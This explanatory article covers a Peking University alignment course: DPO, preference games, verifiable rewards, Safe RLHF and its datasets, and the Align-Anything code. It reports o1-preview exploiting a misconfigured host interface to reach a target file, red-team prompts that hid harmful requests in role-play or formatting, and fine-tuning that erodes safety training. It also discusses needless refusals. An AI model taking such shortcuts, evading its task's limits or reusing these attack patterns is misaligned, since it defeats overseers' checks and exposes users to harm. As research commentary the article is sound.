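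Researchers call this likelihood displacement. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports experiments that link it to semantic correlations among the preference pairs in a training batch. Plausibly, lowering the likelihood of one answer also tends to lower the likelihood of similar answers, including preferred ones.

DPO in its original form is also offline. The developer collects the pairs before training starts and never adds to them. As the policy changes, its answers look less like those in the data, and no annotator has judged its new mistakes.

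Online variants, which have their own entry in the outline, deal with this by repeating a loop. The current policy writes new pairs of answers, a person or another model picks the better answer in each pair, and the policy trains on the result. In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, Shi, Zhou and Du (2024) showed that DPO converges linearly when pairs are drawn uniformly from all possible answers, which means that each step cuts the remaining error by a fixed fraction. With their online sampler, it converges quadratically. In the best case, an error of 0.1 then falls to about 0.01 and next to about 0.0001, whereas halving it at every step gives 0.05 and 0.025. The proof assumes exact gradients, which real training on limited samples doesn't have, so the gain in practice should be smaller.

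Online training produces new answers that must be judged, and for a large training run the affordable way to judge them is with a model. A developer who adopted DPO to avoid a reward model may therefore need one after all, or at least a language model to do the same work.

### RLHF or DPO?

Wang and Yang planned to close this part of the tutorial with advice on choosing between the two methods. In other literature, the main argument for DPO is practical. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes RLHF as needing a lot of memory and hyperparameter tuning, the search for settings such as β that make training work. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, similarly argues that direct methods are far simpler to implement and need fewer resources to experiment with. These advantages also make DPO convenient for teaching, and the group's code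 includes a DPO notebook.

The argument for RLHF is that a reward model, once trained, can score any number of new answers, which companies with large budgets have valued. The statisticians' overview names GPT-4 and Claude 3, both now old models, as products of RLHF. Developers also combine methods. According to Chen, the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi k1.5 model mainly with reinforcement learning, but used DPO as one way to teach a version of it to reason more briefly.

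DPO had many variants by late 2024, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviews them along with DPO's shortcomings. The choice among them may matter less than their number suggests. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues) compares popular direct methods under one controlled training recipe. Methods that merge SFT and preference training into one stage did worse than methods that keep them separate, and the exact score an algorithm uses to rank answers was not the main difference.

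SFT followed by plain DPO is a sensible default for a student or a small laboratory with a fixed set of comparisons. RLHF becomes worthwhile when the developer can generate and score new answers on a large scale and keep checking that the reward model still matches human preferences.

### When no single score fits

RLHF and DPO both rely on the Bradley-Terry model, so they assume that every answer has a score and that people tend to prefer the answer with the higher score, though preferences need not follow this pattern.

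Suppose one annotator ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Scores that matched these majorities would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. A Bradley-Terry model best fits these rankings by giving all three answers the same score, so it predicts 50 per cent for each of these majority preferences, when the true figure is 67 per cent.

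Scores can mislead even without a cycle. For example, A might beat both B and C with 51 per cent of the votes, while B beats C with 90 per cent. If the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, the Bradley-Terry model gives B the highest score, because B wins about 70 per cent of its comparisons and A wins only 51 per cent. A majority would still choose A over B. Whether this is an error is debatable, since A's majority is tiny and B's lead over C is huge. But the winner depends on which other answers happened to be in the data.

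A general preference model does not assume that preferences come from a separate score for each answer. It takes two answers together and estimates the probability that people prefer one to the other. Because there is no longer a reward to maximise, the developer needs a new definition of the best policy. The tutorial's outline uses the minimax winner (spelled "minmax" there), an idea from game theory and voting theory.

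The definition treats alignment as a game between two policies. Each writes an answer to the same prompt, and the one whose answer people prefer wins. For any policy there is some opponent that does best against it. The minimax winner is the policy whose result against its worst opponent is as good as possible:

π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum, over all opponents π′, of P(π beats π′).

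In the cycle, a policy that always answers A wins only a third of the time against an opponent that always answers C, and policies that always answer B or C have the same weakness. A policy that picks each answer a third of the time does better. Against an opponent that always answers A, it draws when it picks A (counted as half a win), wins a third of the time when it picks B, and wins two thirds of the time when it picks C, which averages to one half. The result is the same against B and C, so no opponent can beat this policy more than half the time. If both sides use it, they are in a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither could gain by changing its policy alone. In the example with 51 and 90 per cent, the minimax winner is A.

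Finding the minimax winner by training is harder than defining it. The natural approach is self-play, in which the policy competes against copies of itself. But if the policy mostly answers A, the best reply is C, the best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A again, so training can cycle forever. The average over all the versions may still approach the right mixture, but using it would require the developer to store and run many versions of a large model. Other algorithms converge by changing the game slightly, so they find the equilibrium of the changed game instead of the original.

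In *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) developed a method in which the final version of the model converges to the equilibrium, so the developer can discard the earlier versions. Mingzhi Wang is the first author and Yang the last, so this part of the tutorial is close to the presenters' own research. It also fits Yang's background in game theory better than anything else in the outline. A course that gave preference games as much space as RLHF and DPO would be unusual, but it is not known whether Yang's course does so.

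*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* replaces the two-player game with one in which each policy competes against a population of opponents, because a policy that trains against a single opponent may adapt too closely to it.

How much general preference models help depends on how often real preferences form cycles or near-cycles. If annotators mostly agree, a single score loses little and is much easier to train. The case for general preference models is stronger for a chatbot whose users have different tastes and values. Even then, the minimax winner is a policy that picks at random among answers to a contested question, in proportions no one chose, and a user who asks once sees only one of those answers.

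### Rewards from a program instead of a person

The final part of the tutorial covers verifiers. For some tasks, a program can check a model's answer, and a developer can use the result as the reward, which is called a verifiable reward. The outline lists this alongside test-time scaling, the finding that a model's results improve when it does more computation while answering, for example by writing a longer chain of reasoning.

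Chen explains both through DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. For an experimental version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped SFT and applied reinforcement learning directly to a pre-trained model. It used two rules to reward the model, one for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models because the policy might learn to exploit them and retraining them would complicate the process and take a lot of computing power.

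One of Chen's examples is a request for Python code that sorts a list of numbers and adds 42 at the start. No annotator has to read the code, because a program can check whether it is complete, run it, and apply tests, such as whether the input 3, 1, 2 gives 42, 1, 2, 3. The program can also measure the running time and reward faster solutions.

DeepSeek also replaced PPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no value model. The policy writes several answers to the same question, and GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has −0.58. If all four are correct, or all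 four wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question, so the training questions can't be too easy or too hard for the model.

Chen reports that reinforcement learning with GRPO raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students. The finished DeepSeek-R1 reached 79.8 per cent. Chen attributes part of the improvement to the strength of the pre-trained model, which had 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* similarly says that such training became viable only with models from about 2024 onwards. The experiment shows that checkable rewards can greatly improve mathematical reasoning, but it did not test whether models follow human values.

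The same lecture goes too far in crediting mathematics and code with "avoiding the reward hacking problems of RLHF", where reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the developer didn't intend. Chen's own slides include a counterexample. In a security test, OpenAI's o1-preview model had to break into a program and read a target file. The program was broken, so the model used a misconfigured interface on the host machine to restart it and read the file without solving the intended problem. This happened in an evaluation, but a training run that rewarded the model for reading the file would have reinforced the shortcut. The sorting task has a milder version of the problem. For the input 50, 3, someone has to decide whether "at the start" means putting 42 in front of the sorted list (42, 3, 50) or adding it before sorting (3, 42, 50), and the program then enforces that reading.

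Rewarding only the final answer had other side effects. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. Reasoning models also tend to overthink, even on a problem as simple as 2 + 3, so Moonshot penalised long responses when training Kimi k1.5. To make R1 more usable, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language and a round of fine-tuning on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 general ones. In the last round of reinforcement learning, it kept rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks but used a reward model of human preferences for everything else, because no program can check whether a story is moving or a refusal is tactful. This brought back the risk of over-optimisation.

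Process rewards are meant to give more detailed feedback by scoring each step of the reasoning. For example, a model might solve 3(x + 2) = 21 by writing 3x + 6 = 21, then 3x = 15, then, wrongly, x = 4. A reward for the final answer gives the whole solution 0, even though the first two steps are correct. A process reward model could score the steps 1, 1 and 0, which locates the mistake. It can also mark down a solution that reaches the right answer through two errors that cancel out. In the version of GRPO that uses process rewards, the advantage at any step is the sum of the normalised rewards from that step onwards.

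Neither DeepSeek-R1 nor Kimi k1.5 relied on process reward models, and Chen gives several reasons. It is often hard to tell whether a single step is correct. Automatic labels are unreliable, and human labels are too slow to collect at the necessary scale. A process reward model is also a neural network that the policy can exploit. Chen thinks such models are currently better suited to ranking a few finished answers or guiding a search than to large-scale training. He still sees potential in them because frequent feedback could make training faster and more stable. He suggests combining them with formal verification, in which a program proves that each step follows from the last.

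## How does Safe RLHF train a model to be both helpful and harmless?

Safe RLHF gives each answer two scores, one for helpfulness and one for harm, and trains the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average harm below a limit. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), whose last author is Yang, introduced the method and tested it on a small model that is now several generations old. The public descriptions of the Peking University course don't mention Safe RLHF, but students probably encounter it, because it combines safe reinforcement learning and language models, two of the group's main subjects.

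### Why one label is not enough

Dai and colleagues illustrate the problem with a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and warns about the law, while the other is complete and well organised. To pick the "better" answer, an annotator must weigh harm against helpfulness, and annotators will differ on how to do this. The reward model learns only from the final choice, so it can't distinguish answers rejected as useless from those rejected as dangerous. Training a model to always refuse would make it safe, but it would no longer be useful.

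The group therefore asks annotators separate questions. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure and the resulting dataset. In the first stage, an annotator reads a question and its answer together and checks the pair against 14 categories of harm. The pair counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any category. A harmful question can belong to a safe pair if the answer removes the danger, for example by telling a would-be shoplifter that theft is a crime with serious consequences.

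In the second stage, each annotator ranks several answers to the same question, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. When ranking helpfulness, annotators should ignore law and morality because, according to the guide, "what is important is to get the job done". Detailed instructions for making methamphetamine therefore count as both very helpful and extremely harmful. In the harmlessness ranking, every safe answer must rank above every unsafe one. Among safe answers, one that gives advice or explains the law ranks above a bare refusal, so this ranking also rewards helpfulness a little.

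At first, annotators did both stages in a single pass, and the researchers rejected every batch they received in the first two weeks. Over two months, agreement between annotators and researchers rose from 60–70 per cent to about 90 per cent. Ji and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the two-stage procedure, which replaced one broad judgement of harm with a series of yes-or-no questions.

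It is less clear that separate rankings make annotators agree more. Dai and colleagues report agreement of 69.00 per cent on helpfulness and 66.53 per cent on safety, compared with 61.65 per cent for a single combined preference. In the full BeaverTails dataset, however, agreement was only 62.39 per cent on helpfulness and 60.91 per cent on harmlessness, about the same as for the combined preference; choosing at random between two answers would produce 50 per cent agreement.

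Safe RLHF trains a model on two of the three qualities in "helpful, honest, harmless", because neither ranking measures honesty. Under the guide, annotators should disregard correctness unless a mistake concerns law, morality or personal safety. In one of the guide's examples, a chatbot asked what happened on January 6th describes a Ukrainian presidential election in 2021. This answer counts as safe under the guide, although it is wrong.

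### BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF

BeaverTails takes its questions from existing collections of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, including one from the AI company Anthropic. Its 14 harm categories are hate speech; discrimination; violence; financial crime and theft; privacy violation; drugs and weapons; non-violent unethical behavior; sexual content; controversial topics and politics; misinformation about ethics, law and safety; terrorism and organised crime; self-harm; animal abuse; and child abuse. About 55 per cent of the labels in the full dataset are "unsafe".

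A year later, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong et al., 2024) introduced a successor with more categories and a severity rating. The rating distinguishes an insult from a plan for a terrorist attack, which a plain "unsafe" label would not. Minor harm is short-lived, and the victim recovers without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and calls for professionals or the government to intervene. Severe harm typically affects whole groups for a long time and takes national or international resources to repair.

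| | BeaverTails (2023) | PKU-SafeRLHF (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 16,851 | 44,600 |
| Question-answer pairs | 99,734 | 265,000 |
| Preference comparisons | 361,903 for each ranking | 166,800 |
| Harm categories | 14 | 19 |
| Severity levels | None | 3 |
| Annotators | About 70 people | More than 28 people, assisted by AI |

The BeaverTails abstract reports 333,963 question-answer pairs, but this figure counts each pair once for every annotator who labelled it. Language models wrote more than three quarters of the prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF. This makes a large dataset easier to build, though the prompts may be less varied than the attacks people would invent.

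### The reward model and the cost model

The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings, using the same Bradley-Terry loss as in ordinary RLHF. The cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and assigns a higher cost to the more harmful answer. As with rewards, rankings determine only the differences between costs, but a limit on harm also requires a threshold above which an answer counts as harmful.

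Dai and colleagues solve this by also using the safety labels. For a pair in which y₁ is the more harmful answer, the penalty is

−ln σ( C(y₁) − C(y₂) ) − ln σ( s₁C(y₁) ) − ln σ( s₂C(y₂) ),

where C is the cost, and s is +1 for an answer that annotators labelled harmful and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the Bradley-Terry penalty. The other two push harmful answers above zero and safe answers below it. They amount to comparing each answer with an imaginary one that lies exactly on the boundary and has a cost of zero. If the cost model gives an answer a cost of 2, for example, the penalty from its label is 0.13 if annotators called it harmful and 2.13 if they called it safe.

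The cost model is meant to give harmful answers a positive cost and safe answers a negative one. In the first round of the experiment, it classified 95.62 per cent of test answers correctly. By the third round, this had fallen to 85.88 per cent, so it was wrong about one answer in seven. Training can reduce only the harm that the cost model detects, so a harmful answer with a negative cost is treated as safe.

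### The constrained objective

The goal that Dai and colleagues start from is strict. They want to maximise the average reward R, subject to

C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every answer y the model might give.

Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about every possible answer, so they replace this with a condition on the average:

average of C(x, y) + d ≤ 0.

The number d is a safety margin. It was 0 in the first round of training and 3 in the next two, so the average cost in those rounds had to be −3 or lower.

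To solve the problem, the group uses the Lagrangian method, a standard way to turn a constraint into a penalty. The policy and a multiplier λ, which can't be negative, pull in opposite directions:

minimise over the policy, and maximise over λ, the quantity −(average R) + λ × (average C + d).

For any fixed λ, Safe RLHF trains the policy to maximise R − λC, where R measures helpfulness and C measures harm. The multiplier λ sets how many units of helpfulness offset one unit of harm.

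Suppose the model can give answer A, with a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, or answer B, with a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. A scores 3 − 2λ and B scores 1 + λ. When λ is 0, the cost has no effect and A scores higher, 3 to 1. When λ is 1, B scores higher, 2 to 1. The scores are equal at λ = 2/3, and B scores higher for any larger λ.

The developer doesn't have to choose λ, because the training process adjusts it with the rule

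ln λ (new) = ln λ (old) + α × λ (old) × (average C + d),

where α sets the speed. If the average cost is above the limit, the last term is positive and λ rises. If the cost is below the limit, λ falls.

In the second round, λ started at 0.5 and α was 0.04. With those values and, for simplicity, no margin, training at first favours A, whose cost is 2. The first update adds 0.04 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.04 to ln λ, which raises λ to 0.52. If the model kept giving A, λ would pass 2/3 at the seventh update, and training would then favour B. Once the average cost dropped below zero, λ would start to fall, which keeps the model from becoming more and more cautious after it has met the limit.

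### What an average allows

Limiting the average cost instead of the cost of every answer weakens the guarantee considerably. With no margin, a model that gave answer A a third of the time and B otherwise would have an average cost of zero, which satisfies the constraint. Its average reward would be 1.67, compared with 1 for always giving B. If these were the only two answers, that mixture would be the best permitted policy, even though a third of its answers would be harmful.

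A margin helps but doesn't remove the problem. Nine answers with a cost of −4 and one with a cost of 6 have an average cost of −3, which would have met the limit in the second and third rounds. The average also covers all training prompts, so very safe answers to ordinary questions can offset a dangerous answer to a question about weapons.

Later researchers have looked for firmer guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) builds on Safe RLHF but criticizes it for giving no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet even the average constraint. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that earlier methods had only experimental support. It presents two algorithms that don't need a fitted reward model and proves that they converge to the best policy the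 constraints allow. Like Safe RLHF's constraint, these proofs concern expected cost, so they wouldn't rule out an occasional harmful answer.

A model can also do harm before training ends, if people interact with it to provide feedback. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore requires every version of the model run during training to meet the constraints, including those used only to collect feedback. Safe RLHF has no such requirement. Its initial model already broke the limit, and the researchers wanted harmful answers for annotators to label.

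### From Alpaca to Beaver

The main experiment started from Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 pairs of instructions and answers. Dai and colleagues chose it partly because it gave both harmful and harmless answers, often to the same prompt. They put it through three rounds of Safe RLHF and named the results Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. In each round, the current model wrote three to six answers per prompt, and annotators labelled and ranked them. The researchers trained new reward and cost models, then trained the policy with PPO.

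From the second round, the researchers also wrote prompts meant to draw harmful answers from the model and added the ones that worked to the training data. Some prompts asked the model to play a role or to list the advantages of something harmful. Others hid the harmful request inside a formatting instruction. One asked for a Python program that judges officials by race, which Beaver-v1 wrote and Beaver-v3 refused to write. Sometimes the model refused a request but gave harmful content in the same answer, as when Beaver-v1 declined to name an ideal murder weapon and then discussed several.

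Annotators judged 53.08 per cent of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent of Beaver-v3's. Human evaluators and GPT-4 also compared the models' answers in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess. With the human evaluators, Beaver-v3's rating was 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. With GPT-4, the leads were 245 and 268 points. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 364-point lead would win about 89 per cent of comparisons, and one with a 238-point lead about 80 per cent.

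GPT-4's instructions for judging helpfulness included factual accuracy, which the annotators' guidelines excluded. This may be one reason GPT-4's ratings showed a smaller gain in helpfulness than people's ratings did.

The fall to 2.45 per cent is large, but the test closely resembled the training. The researchers built the evaluation around the same 14 categories and included a tenth of the prompts from each round of their own attacks. The crowdworkers who judged the answers used the standard that had shaped the training data. The result shows that the model learned the group's standard well, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would handle new kinds of attack. The tests also covered only single questions, not longer conversations.

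The safety of a Safe RLHF model's answers also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses tokens. In the BeaverTails experiments, Ji and colleagues found that a Safe RLHF model sometimes still gave harmful answers at a temperature of 1.0, such as advising a mafia boss on using intimidation. Its answers were much safer at 0.001, but few developers would want a chatbot whose answers barely vary.

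Some of the refusals are questionable. When Beaver-v2 explained the advantages of restricting access to education, the researchers counted the response as a successful attack. Beaver-v3 refused and defended open access instead. Such a refusal would be unhelpful to a history student asking why governments have imposed these restrictions. Needless refusals should lower the helpfulness scores, but the researchers don't count them separately.

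### Does separating the two goals help?

Ji and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with ordinary PPO using a single preference that combined helpfulness and harmlessness. With GPT-4 as the judge, the Safe RLHF model beat Alpaca-7B in 85.57 per cent of comparisons for helpfulness and 82.57 per cent for harmlessness. The single-preference model's figures were 65.07 and 68.64 per cent.

The gap was smaller with the newer data, PKU-SafeRLHF. Ji and colleagues used it to compare separate with combined preferences in training three Alpaca models, built on successive generations of Llama. For helpfulness, win rates over the starting models were 87 to 88 per cent with separate preferences and 81 to 84 per cent with combined ones. For harmlessness, separating the preferences raised win rates by more than 5 percentage points for two of the models and by 0.4 points for the one built on the oldest Llama.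 Both experiments changed the labels and the training algorithm together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

The same experiment gives a reason to keep collecting new data. Safe RLHF on BeaverTails, whose answers came from the original Alpaca-7B, made the Llama 2 version more harmless in only 63.8 per cent of comparisons. With PKU-SafeRLHF, which includes answers from newer models, the figure was 94.0 per cent. Better annotation could explain part of the difference, but a cost model, like a reward model, is also likely to be less reliable on answers unlike those it was trained on.

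To test whether the multiplier needs to change during training, Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights improved one goal but worsened the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than Safe RLHF. In principle, training with a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value would target the same policy. Safe RLHF's advantage is that the developer sets a limit on harm and training finds the weight, which would otherwise take many expensive runs.

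*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that take images as well as text, and claims to be the first comprehensive framework for their safety alignment. Images make this harder because a harmless question can become harmful when paired with certain images. For example, "How do I make this?" is fine with a photo of a cake but not with a photo of a bomb.

### Whose idea of harm?

The labels, the cost model and the final test all use the 14 categories to define harm. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators had similar cultural backgrounds, which could narrow the range of preferences in the data, and planned to recruit more widely. But a more varied group would not have changed much under the same rules. Candidates had to match the researchers' answers at least 90 per cent of the time to be hired, and the researchers accepted a batch only if they agreed with 90 per cent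 of a sample. The labels therefore reflect the researchers' standard at least as much as the annotators'.

Parts of that standard are debatable. The annotators' guide lists encouraging users to join demonstrations under violence and incitement, the same category as arson and street shootings. In many countries, encouraging someone to join a lawful demonstration would be harmless. On political topics, the guide calls for neutrality and treats strong opinions as unsafe. Its examples include comments on the US president and the Chinese government.

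The 19 categories of PKU-SafeRLHF include new ones for "endangering national security", "disrupting public order", cybercrime, copyright and human trafficking. Terrorism, child abuse, self-harm and political controversy no longer have their own categories, though broader ones such as violence and physical harm can cover some of them. No such list is neutral, so a developer who uses the data for another country or purpose should check the categories against local law and expectations.

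These choices also affect other researchers' work. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) used 10,000 examples from BeaverTails and, for some experiments, relabelled them with the group's released reward and cost models, treating the models' scores as the truth. This is reasonable for comparing algorithms under controlled conditions, but an algorithm then does well by reproducing the group's idea of harm, including its mistakes.

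### Does safety training last?

A model that meets every constraint may still become unsafe if someone trains it further. Other researchers had already found that a little fine-tuning could make an aligned model unsafe again, sometimes when the new data was not malicious. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose an explanation they call elasticity: after further fine-tuning, a model tends to return to the behavior it learned in pre-training.

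The paper treats a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. There is far more pre-training data than alignment data. If there is k times as much, training on a small amount of new data worsens the model's fit to the alignment data roughly k times as fast as its fit to the pre-training data. The paper compares this to a stiff spring and a soft spring joined end to end, where the soft one stretches more when they are pulled.

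The proof assumes that the text follows a particular statistical distribution and that the model compresses all the data jointly. But developers train on the datasets one after another, so the theorem is better read as a possible explanation of why a real model loses its safety training than as a prediction of how fast.

The first experiment tested whether it is easier to move a model back towards its starting point than forward. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets and saved a checkpoint after each third of the data. They then trained the later checkpoint on answers written by the earlier one ("back") and the earlier on answers written by the later one ("forward"). The training losses for the first and last checkpoints on two of the datasets were:

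| Model | Alpaca data, back | Alpaca data, forward | Safety data, back | Safety data, forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.1666 | 0.2346 | 0.2845 | 0.2883 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.1835 | 0.2345 | 0.2464 | 0.2606 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.2341 | 0.2589 | 0.2277 | 0.2709 |

The loss was lower going back to the earlier checkpoint in all 27 comparisons, though some of the differences were tiny, especially for the Llama 2 models on safety data. The two directions also used different target texts, so part of the gap may exist only because the earlier checkpoint's answers were easier to predict.

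In the second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples from BeaverTails, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones, and scored the answers with the Safe RLHF cost model. Models trained on more safe examples were safer at first, but during the unsafe training they became unsafe faster and ended up less safe than the others. Most of the decline happened early in the unsafe training, and then it levelled off. The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones.

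The effect grew with model size across Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. It also grew with the amount of pre-training across versions of TinyLlama trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. If these trends continue, adding more safety examples of the same kind would be a poor defence for larger models.

Fine-tuning of any kind, including safety training, seems to be shallow compared with pre-training. In another of the paper's experiments, the researchers trained models on negative reviews first and positive ones second, and the models reverted in the same way. So the models don't seem to be opposed to alignment in particular, although the title suggests they are.

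The paper doesn't show how durable Safe RLHF is, because the models it tested got their safety training through SFT and none was a Beaver model. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that cost kept them from testing elasticity systematically throughout pre-training and alignment. Their results matter most for open models, which anyone can retrain. The researchers suggest removing harmful material from the pre-training data so that models have fewer harmful behaviors to return to, but they consider this expensive.

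## What do students do with the group's code?

According to the group's April 2025 announcement, students on the Peking University course do their homework on Align-Anything, the group's framework for training models on text, images, audio and video. The Chinese version adds that students can both train and evaluate models on the platform. The assignments don't seem to be public, but the framework, its documentation and three tutorial notebooks are. These give a fair idea of what students can do with the code, though not of what their teachers assign.

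### The homework platform

PKU-Alignment released Align-Anything in July 2024 under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2024) describe the framework and a dataset, Align-Anything-200K, in which questions and answers mix media. One question asks why a man in a picture is running in terror, and to answer it a model needs the accompanying sound of a barking dog. The dataset also includes "language feedback", which lets an annotator comparing pictures of a ukulele chord write that the finger is on the wrong fret, as well as marking which picture is better.

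The framework's basic methods are SFT, reward modelling, DPO and PPO. In May 2025, it supported all four for models that answer in text, whether the input was text alone or text with an image, audio or video, and for models that take in and produce both text and images. It supported only SFT and DPO for models that turn text into images, video or sound, and only SFT for models that control a robot. For text, the group had also added GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, and two relatives of DPO called SimPO and KTO. Students could therefore try most of the algorithms in the group's cancelled ICML tutorial. The framework's listed methods do not include the preference games from Yang's own research.

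### The older safe-rlhf code

No public page found so far connects the group's earlier repository, safe-rlhf, with the course. The April 2025 announcement mentions only Align-Anything, though a teacher could still have set an exercise with the older code.

The group created the safe-rlhf repository in May 2023 (PKU-Alignment, 2023), and Dai and colleagues list it as the code for their Safe RLHF paper. The project's website, PKU-Alignment's *Constrained Value-Aligned LLM via Safe RLHF*, lists training code for SFT, ordinary RLHF and Safe RLHF, along with trained reward and cost models, safety metrics and a dataset of "up to 1M pairs". To repeat the whole method, a user fine-tunes a base model such as LLaMA, trains the reward and cost models on the two sets of rankings, and then trains the policy against both. A student with little computing time can use the released models to skip the second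 stage.

Align-Anything includes the standard parts of this method (SFT, reward models and PPO), but its table of algorithms has no column for cost models. In March 2025 the group added Safe RLHF-V, the version for models that read images, which also sets a limit on harm. The published list doesn't mention the original text version, so a student who wanted to watch the multiplier λ rise and fall while training a text model would probably have to go back to safe-rlhf.

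### Three notebooks

The group published its three tutorials as notebooks, which mix explanation with code the reader can run, each in English and Chinese. The one on extending a text model to images came out on 15 March 2025, and the one on DPO for text models came out on 27 March. The third, on SFT for models that take images and text, followed on 14 April, a week after the group announced the homework platform and promised a "corresponding tutorial". This may be the one they meant, but the group doesn't call any of the notebooks an assignment.

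Extending a language model to images is the least familiar of the three tasks. A language model can only process vectors, the lists of numbers that represent tokens, so the usual solution is to convert a picture into vectors of the same kind. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that Align-Anything's documentation uses as its main example, works this way. An image encoder divides a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into 576 square patches and describes each patch with 1,024 numbers. A small network called a projector converts each description into the 4,096 numbers that the language model uses for one token. The language model then processes the picture as 576 extra tokens in the prompt.

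The projector has about 21 million parameters, compared with almost seven billion in the language model. Developers typically train the projector alone first, on pictures with captions, and then fine-tune it and the language model together on questions about pictures. The second stage is SFT for an image-and-text model, which the April notebook covers. The group has used its framework for a similar project, Align-DS-V, which it released in February 2025. Align-DS-V adds vision to a small text model derived from DeepSeek-R1.

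### One training run from start to finish

The documentation's longest example covers SFT for LLaVA, and Align-Anything's *Training Configurations* gives a complete command for training the same model with DPO. Together, they show the steps a student would follow.

The student first has to put the data into the form the training method needs. SFT needs questions with complete answers, DPO and reward modelling need a chosen and a rejected answer to each question, and PPO needs only prompts. Public datasets name their fields differently, so the student writes a short function, called a formatter, that converts one dataset's fields into the framework's standard layout.

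The documentation's formatter for image preferences takes a picture, a question, two answers and a number (1 or 2) indicating the better answer. It builds two conversations with the same picture and question, one ending in the chosen answer and the other in the rejected one. If the number is anything else, the formatter returns empty conversations, so a pair marked as a tie would contribute nothing. It also uses a single overall choice, the kind of label the group replaced with separate rankings in Safe RLHF.

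Next, a template arranges the conversation in the format the model learned in training. The framework looks for a custom template first, then for the model's built-in one, and otherwise uses a plain default. The default copies only the text, so it leaves out the marker that some models need to show where a picture belongs. The student might notice only that the answers have little to do with the pictures.

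The example command then trains LLaVA-1.5-7B on SPA-VL, a public dataset of safety preference pairs for models that read images. The student specifies the model, dataset, template, output folder and the module that contains the DPO trainer. A sample settings file specifies three passes through the data. Align-Anything warns that the default settings may not be the best, so the student can experiment with others.

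For each batch, the program runs the model on the data, calculates the loss and updates the parameters. SFT uses the cross-entropy on the answer, while DPO also needs a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. The loss changes from one method to another, but the rest of the loop can stay almost the same. This is probably the most useful thing a student can learn from the example code.

The documentation's version of the SFT step calculates the loss and returns it for the progress log, but neither this step nor the loop around it contains the instructions that update the model. Presumably the real code contains them and the authors left them out to shorten the example. A student who typed in the example as printed would see a loss for every batch, but the model would not change.

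Evaluation comes last and uses separate software. On 31 March 2025, a week before the homework announcement, the group moved its tests into a new repository called eval-anything. A separate test matters a great deal for DPO because the loss doesn't show likelihood displacement. A student should at least compare the trained model with the original on questions that were in neither model's training data. By August 2024, Align-Anything already had a script for comparing two models on the same benchmarks.

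### How much hardware does this take?

A student couldn't run this example on an ordinary laptop. With the standard method, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the computer must store the weights, the gradients and the optimizer's running averages. For seven billion parameters, that is 112 GB. DPO's frozen copy adds 14 GB, making 126 GB before counting the data. The group tested its Nvidia installation on a cluster of H800 processors, which have 80 GB each.

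The sample settings deal with this through DeepSpeed, a program that divides the work among several processors. In its third and most thorough mode, each processor holds only a share of the weights, gradients and averages, so eight processors would need about 16 GB each. But MiniCPM-V, another model that reads images, stops with an error in this mode, so a student who chose it would have to change the settings.

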